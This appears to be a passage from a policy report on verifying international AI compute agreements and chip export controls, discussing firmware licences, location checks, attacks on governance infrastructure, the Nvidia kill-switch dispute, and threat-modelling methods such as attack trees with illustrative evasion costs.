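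Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year for each engagement. A national system would cost far more. Even at $100 per sensor, putting one on each of a million chips would cost $100 million, excluding the cost of analysing the data.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test methods for verifying later AI agreements. Inspectors would get practice against smugglers and dishonest companies, but less against a government that can deny them access.

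### How much cheating matters, and how soon

Supporters of verification often argue that it only has to catch large violations in time for other states to respond. Nuclear inspectors use this approach. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of each kind of nuclear material, roughly the amount a state might need for one bomb, and sets a target for how quickly to detect the diversion of that amount. For highly enriched uranium the target is one month, as IAEA (2026) notes in a report on Iran.

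For AI, finding and stopping a violation must together take less time than the cheat needs to finish. If *N* hidden chips each perform *s* operations per second, a run of *C* operations takes *C*/(*Ns*) seconds. The table uses the earlier figure of 400 trillion useful operations per second for an H100.

| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
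| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

If inspectors find 10,000 hidden chips within a month and other states need two more months to act, those states can stop a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but a run of 10²⁵ will already have finished. Responding takes longer when the evidence is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, and each step gives the cheating state more time to finish its run.

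The argument works well when a state tries to train a leading model from scratch on a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, but it is weaker for large fleets of declared chips, because the same percentage error hides more computing in a larger fleet. If sensors can't account for 5% of the work done by a million chips, a state could hide the equivalent of 50,000 chips and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days.

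Smaller violations can matter too. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. A state could therefore take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and remove its safeguards with at most 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in 29 days. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see its role as giving states time to prepare defences.

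How much cheating states can tolerate depends on why they signed. If they want a rough balance of power, a rival with 5% more computing power than it declared may not be a serious problem. But if the goal is to prevent anyone from building a particular dangerous system, a single successful training run is enough to make the agreement fail.

### When a state leaves openly

A state can also defy an agreement openly instead of hiding its violations. According to the Washington Institute, North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its declaration. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had detected a problem, but other states failed to stop the programme.

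An AI agreement might give the other states little time to respond if one withdrew. A state that left with a million declared chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, if it had secretly prepared the software and data. Even perfect inspections wouldn't give the others more time, because they would already know where the chips were.

If one state leaves the agreement and resumes training, the other could do the same. If both have kept their chips, the state that leaves gains only a short head start, which may not be worth the sanctions and a renewed race. This is the strongest argument for an agreement that relies on verification alone. The argument fails if the first training run after the exit could cause a catastrophe, or if the departing state thinks a few weeks' lead would be decisive.

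Military force could stop the chips but also end the inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and inspectors have been unable to carry out their checks at those sites since. By the end of July 2025, the IAEA's check of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium was overdue by the one-month standard. After further attacks began on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped almost all its safeguards work in the country.

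FlexHEG could in principle stop the departing state's chips without an attack, because the other parties could refuse to sign the next update. But if updates came every three months, a state that left just after one would have time for about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations, even without finding a bypass. Daily updates would prevent the first run, but they would also let other governments stop a state's data centres at a day's notice.

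Petrie and colleagues suggest protecting owners from this kind of pressure by always letting them return their chips to a basic set of rules that limits only cluster size. A state leaving an agreement could do the same, then train a model across several permitted clusters using methods that need little communication between them.

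## Governance features as targets for outside attackers

If governments can stop a rival's data centres by withholding a firmware update, so can anyone who breaks into the system that delivers the updates. While a chip owner attacks a mechanism to escape a rule, an outside attacker uses it against the owner, or against everyone who owns similar chips. The outsider might be a criminal group seeking a ransom, a company trying to learn a competitor's plans, or a state trying to slow another country's AI research.

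RAND's operational capacity grades describe outside attackers better than they describe chip owners, who already have the hardware. A key that controls a million chips might justify an operation at OC5, the highest grade.

### What each part exposes

A licensing scheme with location checks adds or relies on at least five parts that an intruder might want to control.

| Part | Harm to enforcement | Harm to honest owners |
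|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | Smuggled chips get forged licences | Chips stop if the authority loses the key or has to cancel it |
| Licence service | Front companies get renewals they should not | Chips stop as their licences expire |
| Firmware update channel | Chips stop checking for licences | The intruder can disable chips or spy on their work |
| Location records | Smugglers learn what investigators know | Rivals learn who has how many chips, and where |
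| Landmark servers | A diverted chip seems to be in an approved country | A chip that never moved seems to have left |

A thief who steals the licence-signing key can forge licences but can't use them to turn chips off, because a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. Honest owners are at risk when the authority discovers the theft and wants to cancel the key. If the matching public key is in firmware, owners have until their licences expire to install a replacement. If it is built into the circuit, the authority has to either tolerate forged licences or stop every chip that uses the key. An intruder might therefore cause a shutdown just by convincing the authority that the key had leaked.

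The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is more dangerous, because an attacker could use it to sign malicious firmware that removes the licence check and damages honest owners' chips. Rohlf expects states to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it. Such an attack would be worse under CNAS's proposal to block chips whose firmware is out of date, which would leave users "no choice but to update". An owner who distrusted an update couldn't delay installing it until they had seen what it did to other people's chips. The counter that stops evaders from reinstalling old firmware would also stop honest owners from undoing a bad update. A manufacturer could limit the damage by sending each update to 1% of chips first, but smugglers could meanwhile keep exploiting a known flaw in the other 99%.

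Location records might be the easiest part of a governance system to steal without anyone noticing. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip exported from the United States. A competitor could use these records to see where a company was expanding, and a smuggler might learn which front companies the department still trusted. Storing the owners' names separately from the locations would make a leak less useful, but it would slow investigators down.

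An intruder needs to control a landmark server to make a distant chip look close, but can make a nearby chip look distant just by delaying its replies. Delaying replies wastes some of the inspectors' time if a failed location check leads only to an inspection, but it can stop a data centre if a failed check automatically blocks a licence renewal.

### Outages that somebody chooses

An attacker can also flood the licence service with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). The attacker can choose when to start and try to keep the service down until licences expire, whereas an accidental outage ends when engineers fix the fault.

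Suppose a million chips have seven-day licences, which they renew when three days remain. If the attacker keeps the licensing service down for a week, every chip stops, for an average of two days. At $2 per chip-hour, the owners lose about $96 million. With 90-day licences renewed when 30 days remain, the same attack would cost them nothing, but a diverted chip would run for an average of 60 days instead of five.

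An outage can also help smugglers. An authority under attack might send everyone long-lasting emergency licences, including smugglers' front companies it hasn't yet identified. A smuggling ring could then gain from attacking the licensing service even though its own chips depend on it.

### What a chip can't tell

A fail-closed chip can detect that no valid licence has arrived, but not why. The owner may be a smuggler whom the authority refused to license, or a hospital whose renewal an intruder blocked. Any leniency built into the chip therefore helps both, as the table shows.

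| Remedy | What an intruder can still do | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day grace period | Stop chips by blocking renewals for longer | 10,000 diverted H100s get enough extra time for a run of 10²⁵ operations |
| Slowing to 20% of full speed | Take away 80% of honest owners' computing power | 10,000 diverted chips can do the work of 2,000 |
| Reporting without any shutdown | Steal records and cause false alarms | Diverted chips keep working until somebody finds them |

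These figures assume that the intruder controls only the licence service. None of the remedies helps much against malicious firmware, which can ignore the grace period or remove the speed limit.

A grace period is most useful when the attacker can't sustain an outage for long and the regulator worries more about resale than about a state completing one large training run.

During an outage, the authority can do better by sending inspectors to data centres to load emergency licences onto running chips, because inspectors can use information that the chip doesn't have. They could license the chips at a known hospital but refuse a warehouse full of dummy servers. This would require enough inspectors to visit many sites within a few days, and a way to issue licences while the main service was down.

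### Splitting the key

The authority could also split the signing key among several parties and require a minimum number of them to approve each licence, so that one thief or corrupt official could not forge a licence alone. If *k* of *n* keyholders have to sign, any *k* of them can still forge licences together. Because a chip stops when it receives no licence, any *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can also stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

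Suppose there are five keyholders, and an attacker has a 5% chance per year of gaining control of each one, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that an attacker can forge licences | Yearly chance that an attacker can block all renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

With a single keyholder, the chance of each would be 5%, so requiring three signatures out of five greatly reduces both. Requiring all five protects best against forgery, but it makes a shutdown more likely than with an unsplit key. The benefits shrink if all five parties use the same software, because one flaw could then expose them all. Splitting the key also doesn't stop a convincing front company, because all five parties would approve its renewals.

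This problem also affects flexHEG, the plan for treaty-enforcing chips. In the example where five of seven governments must sign each update, any three could stop every chip by refusing to sign, unless owners can fall back on a basic set of rules.

### Nvidia, Beijing and the kill switch

In 2025 Nvidia faced pressure over this issue from both the United States and China. The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) required location checks. It also told the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanisms it considered appropriate. The bill didn't mention kill switches, but it left room for them, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* points out.

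That July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, a hidden way in. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the US government had just allowed sales to resume. Nvidia denied that the chips had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. The regulator published no evidence of one, but a buyer can do little to check such a denial, because the same company makes the chip, its firmware and the keys used to verify both.

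Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security has several layers, so that no single flaw can shut down a system. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with phone features such as remote wiping, which are optional and controlled by the user.

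The bill's supporters reply that it doesn't call for any of this. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the March 2026 version ensures the required mechanisms don't affect how chips function. The Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The June 2026 text says only that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. The Secretary of Commerce therefore has no duty to require one, which is different from a ban. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. A court might still read the text as a ban, but if Congress wants one, it could write that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

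### Which features the arguments touch

Nvidia's argument about single points of failure is strongest against fail-closed licences. Today, an owner can keep using a chip if every Nvidia server goes offline. With these licences, the chip would be less reliable because its owner would depend on a service that somebody else runs and others can attack. Secrecy makes flaws harder for outsiders to find and fix, but an attacker could take down the service even if its designers published every detail. CNAS's point that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or insecure back doors is therefore only a partial answer.

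The argument is weaker against location checks that only report where chips are. An intruder who controls these checks can cause false alarms and learn the chips' locations but can't stop the chips from working. The argument hardly applies to physical audits, which the bill also allows, although the auditors' records could leak.

Reber's examples of products that use Nvidia's chips include CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. The June text exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and all chips in the United States, so it wouldn't affect most of these products. It could still affect a hospital abroad that rents data-centre chips.

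Reber also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device for which the government kept spare keys. The Center for AI Safety is right that this is a poor comparison for a location check, which doesn't read anyone's data. It is a closer comparison for licences, which also depend on keys that an authority has to protect. But the Clipper chip's best-known technical flaw is better evidence about owners escaping a control than about outsiders exploiting one. The flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access.

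The Center for AI Safety also argues that location checks would need only a software update, because chips already have the necessary parts, including attestation and records of temperature and power use. Nvidia already signs its firmware, so a thief with the signing key could do great damage even if Congress never passed the bill. The location check therefore adds fairly little risk to the chip itself. This argument doesn't extend to licences, because current chips don't need regular permission to run. It also doesn't show that location records are harmless. Operators that monitor their chips' power use already have that data, but a central register creates another copy that someone could steal.

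Nvidia has since weakened its own distinction between optional software and imposed controls by requiring some foreign cloud firms to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is still far from a kill switch, but Nvidia has to protect information about where its customers' chips are.

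### Salt Typhoon and access built for authorities

American telephone networks are a useful test of whether outsiders can exploit access meant for the authorities. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and got access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

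A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents are under suspicion. A smuggling ring could similarly use records of suspicious chip owners to learn that it should close a front company before inspectors arrive. The court orders that restrained the police didn't stop the hackers, so legal limits on who may use a chip register wouldn't protect it from theft.

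However, the two agencies didn't say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and a company with poor network security can lose call records whether or not it supports wiretaps. The hackers also stole information rather than shutting down the networks. The case is therefore good evidence that a state would try to steal location records and might succeed, but only indirect evidence about an attack on a licence service.

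### The authority as an attacker

The authority that runs a mechanism can also misuse it without breaking in, because it already has the keys, the records and a legal reason to use them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that governments could use such mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

A corrupt official who sells licences or looks up a competitor's chips is much like any other insider, so splitting keys and logging who views which records should help. Misuse is harder to prevent when it is government policy. A government could refuse licence renewals to a critic's company, or threaten during a trade dispute to stop all the chips exported to a country from working. The 2025 bill had the Commerce Department consider additional mechanisms to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the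 Secretary considered appropriate. The June 2026 text drops that phrase, which narrows the purpose considerably, but keeps "technology leadership" as one of the goals.

A buyer also has to think about future governments. CNAS sees it as an advantage that regulators could require the features now and decide later whether to use them. A chip that a Malaysian buyer bought under one set of rules could later come under another. If enough buyers choose chips from other countries to avoid that risk, the licence will govern fewer of the chips that matter.

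Longer licences give some protection. If chips renew 90-day licences when 30 days remain, a refusal takes at least 30 days to stop a chip. The owner can use that time to go to court, but a smuggler could also keep using the chip. Publishing every refusal would make abuse easier to spot, but it would also warn other front companies that the authority had noticed a pattern.

The strongest protection would be to give the buyer's government a key that could renew licences without US approval. Malaysian companies would then be safe from American pressure, but so would any smuggler the Malaysian government chose to protect. This compromise would not work for chips sold to China, because giving the Chinese government a key would remove the US government's power to stop those chips, which was the reason for requiring licences.

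## Stating the attacker in a feasibility study

Anyone considering giving Malaysia's government its own licence key must decide whether to worry more about American pressure or about smugglers. Security engineers record such decisions in a threat model, which lists what they want to protect, who might attack it, what access and resources the attacker has, and which attacks they exclude.

Engineers have several methods for writing a description of the assumed attacker, and nuclear inspectors have another. Most of the engineers' methods need changes when the system's owner may be the attacker and the thing to protect is compliance with a rule.

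### Four questions and six threats

The simplest method is in Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A product team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. The team may decide to accept a risk and record why.

Early versions of Shostack's threat-modelling questions asked what "you" are working on. He changed this to "we", partly because every threat model takes somebody's perspective and works better when the team makes that perspective explicit. In chip governance, a change of perspective can reverse the answers. Nvidia might worry that a licence check will stop a hospital's chips, while the Commerce Department might worry that it will let a chip in Shenzhen keep running.

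Shostack also advises teams to concentrate on their own part of a system, because wider analysis produces fewer findings they can act on. That advice suits Nvidia's firmware engineers but would mislead a regulator, because an attacker who uses a front company doesn't exploit any part of the chip.

STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, is a more structured way to ask what can go wrong. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues) presents it as a way for Microsoft's developers to find flaws while designing software. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a version for non-experts, who diagram how data moves through the product and check each element against the six kinds of threat. The table shows how the threats change when the attacker is the owner.

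| Threat | Ordinary product | Governed chip attacked by its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider logs in as a customer | A decoy computer answers a location check with a copied key |
| Tampering | An intruder alters stored data | The owner alters the firmware or the usage counter |
| Repudiation | A customer denies placing an order | The owner denies running a training job |
| Information disclosure | A thief reads customers' data | The owner reads the chip's private key |
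| Denial of service | An outsider takes the service offline | The owner unplugs the network so that no reports go out |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains an administrator's powers | The owner, already the administrator, gains the licensing authority's powers |

The list still omits evasions that don't involve the chip. Even if a designer blocked all six threats, the owner could rent computing power in another country.

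Smart cards are the closest precedent for a hostile owner. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, point out that mutually hostile parties may separately control a card's processor, data, programs and network. Control of a governed chip is similarly split. The owner holds the chip, Nvidia signs its firmware, a regulator signs its licences and a tenant may supply the program. For each pair of parties, an analyst can ask what each could do to the other.

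### Protection profiles

The Common Criteria, the certification standard whose attack-potential scores appeared earlier, also provide a format for stating requirements. A protection profile describes what any product of a given type, such as a smart-card chip, must withstand, regardless of who makes it. It lists the assets, the threats and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. The security objectives are then derived from the threats, and the technical requirements from the objectives.

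That chain from threat to requirement is worth copying because it shows which requirements address no threat and can be dropped, and which threats still lack a requirement. People who propose chip governance mechanisms often start with one that looks buildable and look for a use afterwards.

Buyers and vendors normally write profiles for products that buyers want to be secure. For a governed chip, a regulator would have to write the profile, and would first need to check its assumptions. Profiles for server equipment often assume a guarded room and trustworthy administrators, and neither assumption holds if the owner is the suspect. The regulator would also need to list what must exist outside the chip, such as a register and inspectors who visit unannounced. A laboratory's certification that the chip meets the profile wouldn't guarantee that anyone will investigate when the chip stops reporting.

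### Paths to a bomb

Nuclear inspectors already treat the owner as a possible attacker. In the IAEA's acquisition path analysis, analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. In one example, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. The analysts do not judge whether the state intends to do any of this.

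*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes four stages. Analysts gather information about the state's nuclear capabilities, draw the plausible paths, assess each step along them and estimate how long each path would take. Inspectors can then set targets, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time. The agency's Pathfinder software calculates the minimum inspections needed to meet those targets (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026, *PATHFINDER*).

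Path analysis suits AI governance because it covers secret sites as well as declared ones, but it needs three changes. First, there is no agreed significant quantity of computing, so researchers have to choose one. Ten thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at the rate used earlier, slightly more than California's threshold.

Second, leaving out intent makes sense for states, whose intentions are hard to know and can change, but a company's choice of path depends largely on expected profit. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* partly accounts for intent by ranking the paths and then assessing the state's options for cheating or complying.

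Third, nuclear timings are fairly stable. The IAEA allows one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so similar estimates for AI would soon be out of date. The IAEA's estimates also assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion facilities. That assumption would still carry over well to AI, where an inspector could assume that a cheat has already tested its training code.

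### An attack tree for 10,000 chips

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it as branches. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces the idea to Weiss's threat logic trees of 1991, which resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use, and counts more than 30 later approaches. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) takes the cost of the cheapest branch when the attacker can choose between branches, and adds up the costs when the attacker needs all of them.

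Schneier built the method to protect computer systems, so a typical root is "read an encrypted message". For governance, the root should be "break the rule". A tree that starts from "defeat the licence" would leave out two of the four main branches below.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 diverted chips, each as fast as an H100, and wants to run them for a year under a licensing rule. The chips' licences are about to expire, and the attacker will accept the same amount of computing from other chips. All prices are illustrative. They leave out the cost of electricity and buildings for chips the attacker owns, which makes renting look more expensive by comparison than it is.

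- Buy older chips that have no licence check: 31,250 A100s at $8,000 each, or $250 million.
- Rent abroad, which takes both of these:
  - 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, or $175 million
  - front companies to hide the tenant, $5 million
- Defeat the licence, by either of these:
  - opening every chip, $210 million under the earlier cost model
  - finding a flaw that works on all of them, $100 million for a company or $30 million for a state
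- Bribe the issuer, which takes both of these:
  - payments to an official, $2 million
  - a front company with a convincing site, $3 million

The flaw costs the company more because the state already employs the specialists, while the company has to hire them and pay for failed attempts. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an excerpt from a book on server security, makes the same point about attackers who have the skills themselves.

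If cash were the only cost, both attackers would bribe the official. But suppose the company would lose $500 million of business if caught, while the state never accepted the export controls and would lose nothing it values. The table adds the company's expected loss, using invented probabilities of being caught.

| Branch | Company's cash cost | Chance of being caught | Company's total | State's total |
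|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips | $250 million | 10% | $300 million | $250 million |
| Renting abroad | $180 million | 5% | **$205 million** | $180 million |
| Opening every chip | $210 million | 20% | $310 million | $210 million |
| Shared flaw | $100 million | 30% | $250 million | $30 million |
| Bribery | $5 million | 50% | $255 million | **$5 million** |

The state bribes, while the company rents and would switch to bribery only if it thought the chance of being caught was below 40%.

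The difference comes from the penalty rather than the state's laboratories. A shell company with nothing to lose would also choose bribery. A state that valued a treaty at $10 billion would choose renting, at an expected cost of $680 million, if it faced the same chances of being caught. "State" is therefore too vague a label for an attacker unless the study also specifies what that state would lose.

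Trees are also useful for testing countermeasures. If the chipmaker doubled the cost of opening each chip to $40,000, neither attacker would change its plan. If cloud providers compared their records and raised the chance of catching a hidden tenant from 5% to 20%, renting would cost the company $280 million. The company would look for a shared flaw instead, so the measure would raise the cost of its best option by only $45 million.

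Schneier suggests using an attack tree to answer other questions, such as which attack is cheapest without special equipment. A state might look for the cheapest attack that nobody can interrupt. The authorities can arrest the official and stop the renewals, or make a cloud company close the account, but they can't repair a chip that no longer checks its licence. A state that needed a guaranteed year of computing would therefore probably pay $30 million for the flaw.

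### Published verdicts with the attacker put back

Many published studies already contain the information needed to state their verdicts conditionally, but it is spread across the text, a table and an appendix. The table here restates five of these verdicts as conditional statements.

| Published verdict | Conditional version |
|---|---|
| Ansari: workload classification is "currently deployable" in cooperative settings and "near-term" against evasion | A cloud provider can recognise AI training today if the customer neither disguises it nor splits it between providers. Nobody knows how often this would work on a customer who does. |
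| Ansari: location tracking is "near-term" in software and "requires R&D" in tamper-resistant hardware | A regulator could soon detect that a reseller has moved a connected chip far away, if the chip's key stays secret. Keeping the key from a well-equipped laboratory needs further research. |
| Ansari: compute licensing is "currently deployable" for reporting and "requires R&D" for enforcement by hardware | A government can already require developers to report large training runs. It can't yet make a dishonest developer's chips refuse to carry them out. |
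| Avellar and Grunewald: delay-based location checks have "High" effectiveness | The checks should expose a broker's customer who connects diverted chips, if landmarks are close and the limits are strict. They can't locate chips that stay offline, and an attacker with copied keys or control of the landmarks can fool them. |
| Avellar and Grunewald: export document checks have "Low" effectiveness | The checks can catch a careless exporter or a clumsy forger, but not a ring with good forgeries or help from the seller's staff. |

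Ansari adapted his scale from technology readiness levels, which grade how finished a technology is. "Near-term" means that a technology still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Giving that grade to workload classification against evasion is a forecast, and it is shaky without tests on users who try to fool the classifiers. His summary table lists workload classification under both grades without naming the conditions, so a policymaker who reads only the table can't tell which grade applies to a smuggler.

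The two grades for compute licensing differ because they are for different goals, collecting reports and stopping chips. Either grade could still vary with the attacker.

Avellar and Grunewald describe their assumed attackers more explicitly than most. Their appendix names three: well-resourced entities linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies or intermediaries, and firms set up mainly to broker forbidden sales. They rate a method "High" if it is difficult for all three to evade, "Medium" if a sophisticated actor can get around it, and "Low" if a moderately resourced adversary can defeat it alone. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than on tests.

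By those definitions, "High" seems too generous for delay-based checks. Strict limits would defeat dark fibre, but not an attacker who takes over landmark servers, a risk the same paper describes. "High" against brokers and "Medium" against state-linked buyers would fit the paper's evidence better, while the "Low" rating for document checks already fits.

### Objections to naming the attacker

Some people worry that an explicit threat model will lead regulators to demand protection against states, which would block measures that work against everyone else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for tamper protection that may need to withstand states. If regulators required that protection for every use, a firmware licence that would stop careless owners could be delayed for years.

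*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes people who dismiss trusted execution environments (TEEs) because of their many problems, and others who treat them as a solution to every problem of trust. It also describes a sceptic who struggles to find a clear checklist of the problems to solve.

Naming the attacker should help, since a regulator can then adopt a weak measure for the attackers it works well against. But an industry lobbyist can still quote only the verdict for states. Authors can make this harder by giving the verdict for careless owners first and estimating how many violations each kind of attacker commits. Nobody has good figures on this for AI chips, but they would be worth collecting.

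A published threat model might also teach attackers what to do. The IAEA keeps its plan for each state internal, but its public glossary lists ways to deceive inspectors, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another facility for the inspection. This division seems sensible, because smugglers can think of dummy servers without help, and a regulator who has never read about dummies is easier to fool. The details worth keeping secret are unpatched flaws, inspection dates and the names of companies under suspicion.

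Attack trees make it easier to publish an estimate without revealing the details behind it. Schneier notes that someone using a tree as part of a larger one needs only the value at its root, which suits an agency that wants to compartmentalise its expertise. A regulator could publish "between $20 million and $60 million for a company" and keep the branches secret. Outsiders would then have to trust the estimate, so independent reviewers with clearance should check it.

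The hardest objection to answer is that attackers change faster than reports. TEE.fail brought an expensive attack within an amateur's budget. Suppose an AI model let a few trusted employees find the shared flaw for $20 million, with a 10% chance of being caught. The company's expected cost for that branch would fall from $250 million to $70 million, far below the cost of renting. A regulator relying on a verdict based on the old figure would then send its investigators to cloud providers while the company ran its own chips.

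If a study left out its assumed attacker, its verdict on feasibility would go out of date just as quickly, and readers couldn't tell which assumption had failed. Schneier expects the values in an attack tree to change, and recalculating a small tree takes minutes once someone has a new price for an attack. Finding that price is expensive, because a regulator would have to pay specialists to keep attacking the mechanism after the study came out.

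### What a study should state

Besides the parts of the verdict itself, a reader who wants to check or update it needs to know how the authors arrived at it. A study should state:

1. Whose perspective the authors take, and what size of violation matters to them, in chips, operations or stolen files.
2. Who holds the hardware, and who controls the firmware, the keys and the records.
3. Each attacker's money, skills, access and time, and what it would lose if caught.
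4. Each attacker's cheapest way to break the rule, including ways that leave the mechanism untouched.
5. Which attacks the authors left out, and why.
6. Whether the evidence comes from people trying to defeat the mechanism, from tests with cooperative users or from the authors' judgement.
7. What else has to work, such as a chip register, unannounced inspections or an agency that follows up missing reports.
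8. The date of the estimates, and the events that should prompt a new one, such as a published class break or a sharp fall in the price of an attack.
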